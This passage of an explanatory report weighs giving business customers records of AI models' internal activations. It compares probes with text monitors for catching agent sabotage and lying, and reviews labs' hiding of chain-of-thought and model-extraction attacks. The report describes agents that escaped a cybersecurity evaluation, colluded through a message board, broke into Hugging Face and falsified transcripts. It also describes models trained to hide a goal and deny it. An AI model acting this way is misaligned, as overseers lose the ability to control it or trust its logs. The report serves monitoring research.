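A better test of added value is to compare a probe with a text monitor on the same agent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Telling FIBS*, using several large open-weight models. They gave each agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, told it to carry out a hidden side task as well. They had trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contained false statements. The text monitors were language models that read what the agent had done up to each step, but not its reasoning or system prompt. A customer who logs every action but doesn't receive the reasoning is in a similar position.

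The researchers compared the detectors using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful step a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage by agents, their best probe scored 98.7% and the best text monitor scored 97.7%. On BashArena, another benchmark, they scored 98.0% and 97.6%.

The difference was larger when the researchers set each detector to flag 1% of the harmless steps. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor running on Kimi K3, another large open-weight model. This is the strongest evidence so far that activations can reveal misconduct in an agent's actions that a text monitor misses.

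A customer could not get this result from a passive log. After every tool call, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers, and compared the probe's scores for the two. The useful activations come from that extra exchange, so a lab would have to run it alongside the agent's normal work. In the longer BashArena runs, the probes needed a more specific question about a hidden side task to keep false alarms down, and a customer may not know what to ask about. The agents were also following instructions to misbehave, which may be easier to detect than uninstructed misconduct.

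The comparison may also understate what text monitors can do. Several commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The comparison leaves out monitors that read the agent's reasoning, which Hollinsworth and colleagues describe as the most powerful text-based monitors.

In some of their other tests, it was impossible to tell from the text whether a model was lying. They questioned models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. A model without the goal could give the same denial truthfully. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the true denials in one such pair of models with an AUROC of 99.5%. A customer whose logs contain only the denial cannot tell whether it is a lie.

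One model the team trained steered questions about computer chips towards renting from a fictional cloud provider when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model stopped promoting the provider, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials, even though the hidden goal was still in its weights. The researchers suggest that the model did not "believe" it had the goal in this context. A record with no flags in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves in another.

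Even here, customers might not need activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Across eight models with hidden goals, this method achieved a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. Those probabilities are part of the model's output, so a lab could provide them without exposing anything from the model's middle layers. The best probes did beat this method at monitoring agents' actions.

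Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite studies in which probes matched or beat text monitors at predicting unsafe responses and detecting strategic dishonesty. They also cite one study in which access to a model's internals did not help an automated auditor, and another in which probes failed on some of the hidden-goal models that their own probes later classified well. Their new training data and more elaborate probes may explain the improvement, but no independent team has yet repeated the result.

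### What the Hugging Face break-in reveals about logs

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident can support either side of the argument about internal records.

OpenAI had ordinary evidence of trouble weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Its technical report describes a security alert on 27 June, when agents scanned its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the evaluation and found agents using Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages, as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI shut down the affected installation and made repairs, then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later.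 Agents regained internet access on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI also had a tool for reading the agents' chain of thought, but it was not running on this work. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is OpenAI's own judgement, made with hindsight, but the reasoning was not subtle. OpenAI's timeline quotes an agent that wrote "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" after confirming that a set of exposed Hugging Face credentials worked. A monitor for activations would not have helped either if OpenAI had left it switched off. Even if it had been running, its alert might have received the same response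 as the one on 27 June.

The argument for an internal record comes from the investigation afterwards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also tried to tamper with logs. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's finding that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. All the falsifications were small, but METR could not rule out having missed more skilful ones.

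The investigators had no record of activations to check these transcripts against. They also could not query the main model involved, a research prototype, because OpenAI said even its own staff had no access to it.

Recomputing the activations later would not have fully solved the problem, because a replay starts from the transcript. If the transcript was falsified, the replay would produce activations for text the model may never have processed. A record saved while the agents were running, somewhere they could not reach, would provide an independent check. But a protected copy of the original tokens would probably expose most of the same tampering, and any business can demand one without asking for access to a model's internal state. The falsified transcripts are therefore a stronger reason to protect logs than to add J-lens words to them.

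Henry, who builds probes, argues that a monitor reading a model's activations would at least not depend on what the agents wrote. He concedes that his probes detect concepts, not intent. An agent testing Hugging Face's security with permission would presumably represent "credentials" and "exploit", as an attacking agent would.

### How many alarms would be real?

Finding a problem in one transcript is much easier than finding it in all of a company's traffic. Küsters makes this objection to chain-of-thought monitoring in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, and it also applies to activations.

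A company's agents might take 1,000,000 steps a day, 10 of them harmful. A probe that catches 90% of harmful steps and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be real. These figures are illustrative, and no lab has published such rates for a customer's agents.

Now suppose the company already logs writes to sensitive files. All 10 harmful steps include such a write, but so do 2% of the harmless ones. The company could require both signals before raising an alarm:

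| Rule | True alerts a day | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive file write | 10 | about 20,000 |
| Probe | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Both together | 9 | about 20 |

Neither source of evidence is usable alone here, but a small security team could examine the 29 alerts a day that the combined rule produces. The best argument for an internal record may therefore be that it narrows down the alerts from existing logs, even if it rarely reveals anything by itself. A text monitor with the same error rates would help just as much, so measuring the probe's extra value requires comparisons like the one by Hollinsworth and colleagues. They set their detectors to a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in this example. At that setting, the combined rule would raise about 200 false alerts a day.

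The calculation also assumes that the probe's mistakes are spread evenly over all harmless steps. If the probe tends to react to passwords and account details, as some of the Barclays features suggest, its false alarms will be concentrated on sensitive files, and the filter will remove fewer of those false alarms. Counting steps can make the task look harder than it is. If all 10 harmful steps belong to one attack, catching any one of them may be enough, so the company could use a stricter threshold.

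A high AUROC does not remove these difficulties, because it measures how well a detector ranks examples, and someone must still choose a threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier research in which a detector scored 0.998 without necessarily identifying malicious content. It also cites a model that scored 0.94 at predicting failures, although intervening on its warnings could make agents less successful. An alarm can do more damage by stopping legitimate work than the errors it prevents would have done.

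### Before, during and after an action

No form of the record would let a customer block a word before the model produces it. Mitiga conceded that only the provider can act in time. Interrupting a longer task is more realistic, because the customer can hold a tool request while checking an alert, but the lab would need to send the alert with the request or very soon after. In the second benchmark that Tatsat and Shater used, agents made their first mistake within the first two turns on average, which leaves little time to intervene. The Hugging Face attack unfolded over several days, though, and OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor raises a concern, which would have been fast enough to interrupt that attack. An alert or a probe score is more practical here than a stream of J-lens words, because software has to decide whether to hold the request.

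Speed hardly matters when investigators are reconstructing an incident, and they can tolerate some false leads. J-lens words or written descriptions would be more useful to them than an alert, which gives no explanation. For example, the readout suggested why Claude had ignored the planted search results.

Records of individual agents may still not show the cause of a failure. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that some failures arise from how an agent's parts and tools interact, and that explaining each component separately does not explain the whole system. The Hugging Face investigators needed the message board as well as the transcripts to understand how hundreds of agents had worked together.

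The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Investigators with that access could recompute activations from an intact transcript. Customers of a closed model can't, and if the lab retires the model, perhaps nobody can. After an incident, a customer can get this evidence only if the lab saved it beforehand, or if the lab still has the model and agrees to run it again.

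## What did labs decide about showing written reasoning?

Labs have already decided whether customers may read a model's chain of thought, and that decision is the closest precedent for giving them records of its internal state. Customers want the text for debugging and monitoring, but competitors could also use it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic started from different positions, but by late 2026 all three gave customers summaries and withheld the full text.

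### OpenAI's reasons for hiding it

OpenAI decided first, in September 2024, when it released o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that users would see a model-written summary instead of the chain of thought itself. The company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

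OpenAI fully explained only the monitoring argument. It hoped to check the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating its user. That would work only if the model could write its reasoning freely, so OpenAI could not train the model to keep that reasoning polite or within policy. Without that training, the reasoning might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to see, so OpenAI hid it.

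The same argument could apply to some internal records. In the blackmail test described earlier, the J-lens listed "murder" for a Claude model that then behaved well. A customer who saw that word might complain, and the lab would then have a reason to train the model until such words disappeared. Alerts carry less of this risk because they don't show the words that triggered them.

OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. The developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took it to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training models on the reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision. OpenAI admitted that the decision had disadvantages and tried to compensate by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a mid-2025 post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, says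 that developers who used o1 through the API paid for every token of reasoning but didn't receive even the summary that other users got.

### Open reasoning, then summaries

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and showed every user the model's full chain of thought. The feature was popular, and Asimov's Addendum reports that it put pressure on Western labs to show more reasoning. But OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building R1 by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to imitate it. The risk of distillation gave labs a reason to hide their models' reasoning.

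For a few months, two of OpenAI's rivals showed more of their models' reasoning than OpenAI did. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. 9to5Google reported that users of Google's Gemini app could select "Show thinking" to see Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. Google also showed developers the raw text in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, although it had removed that text from the API.

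Both companies changed course in May 2025. Google replaced the raw text in AI Studio with summaries and began offering summaries through the API. Anthropic released Claude 4 with a smaller model to condense long reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4*, only about 5% of cases needed condensing, because most reasoning was short enough to show in full. Customers who wanted the full reasoning in every case could ask the sales team about a "Developer Mode".

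Anthropic said it wanted to "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). Dataconomy reported that the summaries were also meant to protect Anthropic's "competitive advantages". Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, emphasised convenience, saying that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app. He did not mention copying, but VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* notes that hiding the reasoning makes a model much harder to copy through distillation.

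### What developers said they lost

Google's change provoked a long thread, *Massive Regression*, on its developer forum. One user had repeatedly found, by reading a model's reasoning, that it had slightly misunderstood the question or failed to process a document. VentureBeat quoted others who said that they now had to guess why the model went wrong, and that the raw text had helped them tune their agents. A wrong answer looks the same in a log whether the model misread a file or never opened it, and a summary can omit the line that shows which happened.

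Kilpatrick was sympathetic, writing in *Massive Regression* that "the value is clear" and that restoring raw reasoning to AI Studio was "something we can explore". He could imagine raw reasoning becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems, because complex systems need to be observable. His comments support the general case for telemetry, but he did not commit to restoring the text.

The raw text may be less informative than it looks. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of it, and that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. He also doubts that the text explains how a model reaches its answer. In several experiments, models trained on false reasoning paired with correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning. These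 results are a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as proof of what a model intended. They matter less for debugging, because a developer who spots a likely misunderstanding can correct the prompt and run the task again.

Kambhampati expects summaries to be easier to read, but he questions how well they reflect what happened inside the model. Customers can't check because they don't have the original. A separate model writes the summary, and *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude on its cloud service, AWS, warns that the prompt given to that model may change. A security rule that searches summaries for a particular phrase could then stop working even though neither the customer nor the agent had changed anything. Mitiga asks for a fixed schema to avoid this kind of problem.

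### Reasoning that customers store but cannot read

Hiding the reasoning created a technical problem for agents. When a model calls one of the customer's tools, it stops until the customer's software runs the tool and returns the result. The model has no memory between requests, so it must be given its earlier reasoning to continue where it left off. The lab can keep that reasoning on its own servers, but some customers do not allow the lab to retain their data.

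The labs encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer with the model's response. The customer, who doesn't have the key, stores it and returns it with the tool's result. The lab's servers then decrypt it and add it to the text the model reads. OpenAI calls the field that holds the encrypted reasoning "encrypted_content", Anthropic calls it a "signature", and Google calls it a "thought signature". Google has enforced the return of thought signatures since Gemini 3, according to its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*.

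Customers pay for the full reasoning at all three labs, including the parts they can't read. They have a strong incentive to send it back with later requests. Mozilla AI's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* cites an OpenAI test on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the hidden reasoning between turns and automatically condensed long conversations. OpenAI made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from preserving the reasoning.

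A business can log encrypted reasoning but can't search it for the cause of a mistake. Encryption also interferes with a common debugging method, editing an earlier message and rerunning the agent from that point. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes any reasoning that came after the edited text. Recent Claude models check for similar changes, and the request may fail with an error. If an agent behaves differently after a developer corrects a suspicious tool result, the cause may be the correction or the loss of the agent's earlier reasoning.

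Switching supplier has the same effect, because one lab can't decrypt another's reasoning. The customer can give the new model a plain-text account of the work so far, but Mozilla AI points out that this passes on the conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Mozilla AI has an interest in the issue, since it is building Otari, an open-source tool that gives developers control over their own model infrastructure. The labs confirm the restriction in their own documentation, and it also applies to some switches between models from the same lab. OpenAI discards the reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation, and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read the reasoning that either of them produces.

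Engineers can solve some of the practical difficulties. Helix's *Adding support for Gemini thought signatures* (2026) describes failures in proxies, programs that let one application use models from several suppliers. An agent's first tool call worked, but the next request failed because the proxy had not returned Google's signature. Helix fixed this by saving the signatures and sending them back, which kept the agent running but still didn't let its owner read the reasoning.

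### What customers can see in late 2026

The three labs' developer guides describe similar arrangements:

| Lab | What a customer can read | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary | Request it; the latest models may require OpenAI to verify the organisation first |
| Anthropic | A summary | Request it on newer models; Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models include it by default |
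| Google | A summary, which may be empty | Request it |

Anthropic's *Thinking* states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Asking Claude directly may not work either, because some models refuse to write out their internal reasoning in an answer. The API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction".

Labs no longer seem to advertise exceptions for selected customers. In October 2025, Anthropic still told customers in *Extended thinking* to contact sales in the "rare cases" where they needed Claude 4's full output. In January 2026, AWS still directed its customers to their account teams. Anthropic's current explanation of summaries doesn't include this option. Private arrangements may still exist, but a business can't count on getting one. OpenAI's stated rule against exposing raw reasoning has no exception for enterprises or researchers. More than a year after Kilpatrick's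 reply, Google's *Gemini thinking* describes only summaries and encrypted signatures.

Outside researchers occasionally get more of a model's written reasoning than customers do, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. But AISI had planned to rely on summaries for its monitoring, so even a government tester may not work from the full text.

Whoever runs an open-weight model, by contrast, can read every token it writes. OpenAI's API has a field for readable reasoning, but according to a post on its developer forum, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, the field is for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. A business can therefore get complete reasoning logs only if it uses open-weight models instead of the labs' closed ones.

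### Will labs share more or less?

This history is somewhat encouraging for Mitiga. API customers received no reasoning from o1 at its launch and none from Gemini for several months, but OpenAI and Google now offer summaries of their models' reasoning. All three labs have accepted that customers need some view of a model's intermediate work. A lab that refuses to release J-lens scores might still agree to send alerts or a few probe scores.

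Access to the original text, however, has decreased. Anthropic's customers could read everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning, and most of what Claude 4 wrote. For models up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic promises in its current guide only that the first few lines of the summary will be more detailed than the rest. With Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* in April 2026, the summary starts from the first token, and customers receive it only if they request it.

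Labs may be narrowing access to written reasoning because their models are becoming more valuable to copy. OpenAI's safeguards against distillation and the reported reference to Anthropic's competitive advantages support this explanation. The evidence is weaker for the change in Anthropic's default, since the company says that leaving out the summary lets the final answer start sooner. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it removed the offer of full access from its guide.

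Labs have made summaries more widely available while restricting the full text. None of the three labs is known to have restored raw reasoning to a closed model after customers complained. Judging by this record, customers who press for access to a model's internal state are more likely to get alerts or scores than raw activations.

### Where the comparison fails

Reasoning text is unusually easy to copy. Anyone can read it without special tools, and a competitor can train another model on it to write the same steps. Activations can't serve as training text because they are lists of numbers whose meaning depends on the weights of the model that produced them. The labs' main commercial reason for hiding reasoning therefore applies less directly to activations, although activations might reveal other things about a model.

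Labs' decisions about written reasoning are a closer precedent for the more readable forms of internal record. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder are prose, so a competitor could train a model on them much as it could on a summary. J-lens words are also readable, but a list such as "fake, injection, fraud" leaves out the steps that connect the words. An alert contains almost nothing for another model to imitate, so a lab could refuse to show its model's reasoning text and still agree to send alerts without contradicting itself.

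Customers also have less leverage to get records of a model's internal state than they had with written reasoning. Developers had used Gemini's raw reasoning before Google removed it, so they could name the mistakes it had helped them find. No customer of a closed model has ever had a log based on the model's activations. No frontier lab offers such a log either, so labs don't face the kind of competitive pressure that DeepSeek created by showing its model's reasoning.

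Activations also differ from written reasoning in the work they require of labs. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought anyway, and labs had to add summarising models and encryption to keep it from customers. Withholding activations takes no work, but a lab that wants to provide anything more useful than raw numbers has to build and maintain tools to interpret them.

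## How much of the model would the record give away?

Mitiga predicted that labs would object on grounds of intellectual property but did not say which property. A lab might want to protect four things: the model's weights, its architecture, its abilities, and text the lab hides from customers. Anyone who had all of the weights could run a copy of the model. The architecture is the plan of the network, including its number of layers and its width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). Competitors can copy a model's abilities through distillation without having the weights or the architecture. The hidden text includes the lab's own system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and the raw chain of thought.

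An alert reveals almost none of this, while raw activations reveal something about all four. Records between these two extremes are harder to judge, and the best evidence about them comes from research on ordinary output scores.

### What word scores reveal

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its final activation, h, by the output matrix W, which has one row for each token:

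scores = W · h

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Olmo 3 8B, an open-weight model, has 100,352 tokens and a width of 4,096. Only 4,096 numbers therefore determine each set of 100,352 scores, so the scores can't vary independently. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed that an outsider can exploit this.

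Suppose a model has a width of 3 and a vocabulary of six words. Someone sends it four prompts and receives these scores:

| Word | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| price | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| fake | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| supplier | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| fraud | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| email | 2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |

No mixture of columns A and B produces column C, but column D equals A plus B minus C in every row. For "invoice", 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and for "fraud", 1 + 4 − 1 = 4. Any fifth column would also be a mixture of A, B and C, because three numbers inside the model determine all six scores. Since every column after the third is a mixture of the first three, the observer concludes that the width is 3. Real scores contain rounding errors, so researchers use singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, to estimate how many columns are independent.

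The table also reveals part of the output matrix. The score for "supplier" is always the score for "invoice" plus the score for "price", so the "supplier" row of W must be the sum of the other two rows. The observer can't learn the numbers in those rows, because the scores would stay the same if the lab doubled every number in h and halved every number in W. In general, an observer can recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix.

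In early 2024, APIs did not return scores for every token. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and calculated how far each token's score was from the reference token's. They repeated this across the vocabulary to reconstruct the complete set of scores.

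Recovering the output matrix cost about $4 for OpenAI's small ada model and $12 for babbage, and revealed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width cost $200 for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and $800 for another, and the team estimated that recovering their matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the widths, but asked the team not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same weakness independently, measured a width of about 4,600 for that model. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and corrupted responses would inflate the estimate.

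Neither team could rebuild a whole model this way. In Olmo 3 8B, the output matrix contains about 411 million numbers, roughly 5% of the model, and the share is usually smaller in larger models. Carlini's team saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the next one. Finlayson's team argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. They also recommended leaving the scores available, because customers could use them to detect when a provider had changed its model without saying so.

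OpenAI and Google took a stricter view and changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to the survey of access in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026), no token probabilities are available for GPT-5 or Claude, the top 20 are available for GPT-4 and Gemini, and the top five are available for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A lab that withholds probabilities for the words its model writes will probably be reluctant to provide them for words the model doesn't write.

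Later research has found more information in the scores, but extracting it takes much more computation. In most models, the final activations all have roughly the same length, so the scores lie on a many-dimensional ellipse. Fitting that ellipse would reveal more of the output matrix. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) report in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that the computation grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 64. They demonstrated the method on a model with a million parameters and consider it infeasible for production models.

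### Full J-lens scores would leak in the same way

The J-lens reads a model's middle layers, but it uses the model's own output matrix W to turn the converted activation, J · h, into word scores. J · h contains as many numbers as the model's width, even after rescaling. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, but taking the logarithm of each probability recovers the scores apart from one constant per log line, which an observer can remove by subtracting the average. An observer with full J-lens scores should therefore be able to work out the model's width and part of its output matrix. This is an inference from the formula in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and apparently no one has tested it on J-lens scores.

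The attack would be easier than it was in 2024. Finlayson's team estimated that getting one complete set of scores from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would take 25,000 API calls. A full J-lens log would contain a complete set for every token at every recorded layer, and all those layers share the same W. For a model with a width of 4,096, slightly more than 4,096 log lines would be enough to reveal W, and an agent could produce that many by reading one long web page.

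Once the customer had recovered W up to an unknown square matrix, it could also convert each line of scores back into J · h, up to that same matrix and an unknown overall length. If J discards little information, the full scores are close to a copy of the raw activations in an unknown coordinate system. A lab that refuses to share raw activations would then gain little protection by offering full J-lens scores instead.

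Adding random noise to the scores would help only partly. In a small simulation with a width of 64, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) recovered the width correctly even when the noise was as large as the scores. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, so a lab could protect the matrix by adding noise, but this would also make the scores less accurate for honest customers.

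Sending fewer scores is a better defence. To measure the model's width, an outsider needs scores for more tokens than that width. A customer who receives concept scores for 50 chosen words can't tell from them whether the width is 100 or 10,000. A lab could choose the 50 words most relevant to security and still give the customer numerical scores to set thresholds on.

Lists without scores are safer still, provided they are short. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed that a large collection of rankings of the whole vocabulary approximately reveals the output matrix W, which researchers had generally assumed was protected if the scores were hidden. This works because tokens that repeatedly rise and fall together in the rankings have similar rows in W.

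For Pythia 70M, a small open-weight model with a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the attack had limited success until the lists were about 16,000 words long. With shorter lists, the matrix of a sibling model trained on slightly different data was closer to the true matrix than the recovered one was. Finlayson and colleagues suggest limiting lists to as many words as the model's width, although that limit would reveal the width. Five or ten J-lens words would be far below it.

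The result comes from output rankings, not J-lens lists, and recovery improved as the researchers collected more rankings. A permanent feed would keep supplying rankings. The lab would also have to be careful about customisation, because customers who could exclude chosen words and rerun the same prompt could recover the complete ranking by repeatedly excluding the top word.

Any form of record that identifies layers may also disclose the model's depth. If a log numbers its last layer 80, the model has at least 80 layers. The lab could reduce this leak by giving an approximate position, such as "middle of the model", or by recording only one layer without a number.

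### What raw activations would add

Anyone can find the model's width from raw activations by counting the numbers in a log line. The activations could also help someone copy more of the model than its output layer, which is as far as the 2024 attacks got.

Khilar argues that those attacks stopped there because final scores don't contain enough information about the weights below. In one simulated model, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in a weight matrix could change without affecting any output. The model received a narrow range of inputs, so the proportion may be different in real models. But the example shows why more queries wouldn't necessarily reveal more weights.

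A customer with activations from two neighbouring layers would have both the input and the output of the computation between them, and could train a replacement for that layer. If the log covered every layer, the customer could do this for the whole model. The replacement layers could have different weights from the originals, as long as they behaved similarly on the text the customer cared about.

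This attack is speculative for a frontier model, because the layers are very large and small errors in each replacement could build up over dozens of layers. Still, imitating one layer at a time is easier than imitating the whole model from its written answers, and a lab could reasonably refuse to share activations from every layer for this reason alone. Sharing the activations of a single middle layer would not make the attack possible.

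### Recovering hidden prompts and reasoning

A more immediate risk is that internal records could reveal hidden text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, different texts almost never produce the same activations. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two texts that did. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from activations.

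Such a reconstruction is possible because the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Someone with the model's weights can try possible first tokens until the computed activation matches the logged one, then do the same for the second token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies GPT-2, an older open-weight model, adds that the proof of uniqueness guarantees a single correct answer but not an efficient way to find it. The proof also treats activations as exact numbers, whereas real models round them.

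A customer of a closed model can't check its guesses this way because it doesn't have the weights. It could instead send its agent many known texts, collect the activations, and train another model to translate activations back into text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers recovered prompts from a model's output probabilities. Its appendix extends the uniqueness result from activations to those probabilities. The result may also hold for full J-lens scores, since they preserve so much of the activation.

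A customer could decode records from some layers with little help. The first layer's activations encode little more than the current token, so each token would have its own pattern in the log. A customer could learn these patterns by sending known words, then use them to read the hidden ones. In the last layers, the J-lens mostly shows the next output token, so even an unscored list of top words from those layers could reproduce a hidden chain of thought almost word for word.

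A lab would lose little by omitting these layers, because they are the least useful for finding unspoken concepts. The middle layers would still give away some of the content. In a test Anthropic describes, Claude silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, and the J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven", though Claude wrote neither. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder would reveal the general subject of a hidden prompt, but the names and quotations in those descriptions would be unreliable.

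How much this matters depends on who wrote the text. A customer learns nothing new by recovering a prompt it wrote itself, although it would need to protect the log as carefully as the prompt. Recovering the lab's system prompt or the model's raw reasoning matters more, because the lab has chosen to withhold them. Sending the customer encrypted reasoning together with the activations that produced it would largely defeat the encryption.

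Pausing the recording while the model reads hidden instructions or writes hidden reasoning might not fully protect that text, because later activations can still carry information from it. The pause would also leave out the reasoning, which is where a customer would most want to know what its agent is planning. Probe scores avoid much of this conflict. A single number per token for "prompt injection" reveals very little about the wording, so the lab could score the hidden reasoning without disclosing it. OpenAI's misalignment alerts already work in a similar way, using reasoning that the customer can't read in full.

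### Would a copier learn more than it does from outputs?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed distillation campaigns against their models in 2026. The copiers presumably worked from the outputs that ordinary customers receive, so keeping internal records private doesn't prevent distillation. The added risk of releasing a record depends on how much more copiers could do with it than with those outputs alone.

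Full J-lens scores would probably help someone copy the model. When a model writes one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a copier learns which token it chose, which is at most about 17 bits of information. A full set of scores also shows how strongly the model favoured every alternative. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) note that complete outputs are useful for distillation, and suggest that APIs may withhold them partly to prevent abuse. J-lens scores would provide similar detail about the middle of the model, where the copier currently sees nothing.

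Raw activations contain still more detail but are less convenient to use. Engineers who own two models sometimes train the smaller one to match the larger one's activations as well as its answers. A competitor could try the same thing with a customer's log. It would first need to map one model's activations onto the other's, because the same position in each list of numbers may represent different things. It is uncertain how much this would help someone copy a frontier model. Carlini's team left open the simpler question of whether stealing the output layer is any more dangerous than ordinary distillation.

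Top J-lens words would help a copier less. They might still be useful where the lab hides the model's reasoning, since they sometimes show intermediate results in the right order. A copier could try adding "nine" to its training examples for the arithmetic problem above. But the copier can infer many such steps from the question and answer, and would have to remove the irrelevant words the lens also produces.

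Probe scores and alerts mainly expose the detector. A customer could label its own texts with the lab's prompt-injection scores and train a competing detector on them. If the lab also provided the raw activations, the customer could calculate the probe's weights directly. The simple probe described earlier has one unknown weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, so for a model with a width of 4,096 the customer would need about 4,097 suitable log lines.

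The table applies these findings to all seven forms. The entries are inferences, because the published attacks used output scores or the activations of models that the researchers could run themselves. The entry for sparse autoencoder features is particularly uncertain, because each log line would show scores only for the active features.

| Form of the record | Weights | Architecture | Abilities | Hidden text |
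|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Possibly enough to imitate each layer, if the log covers them all | Width, and often depth | Probably a substantial help | Often recoverable word for word |
| Full J-lens scores | Part of the output matrix | Width, and often depth | Probably some help | Probably recoverable in part |
| Top J-lens words | Very little from short lists | Depth, if layers are numbered | Some intermediate steps | The subject; exact words in late layers |
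| Sparse autoencoder features | Unclear | Unclear | Probably little | The subject |
| Probe scores | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Help in copying the detector | Very little |
| Natural language autoencoder | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Prose that a competitor could train on | The subject, with errors |
| Alert | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Slight help in copying the detector | Almost nothing |

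### Publication, contracts and monitoring

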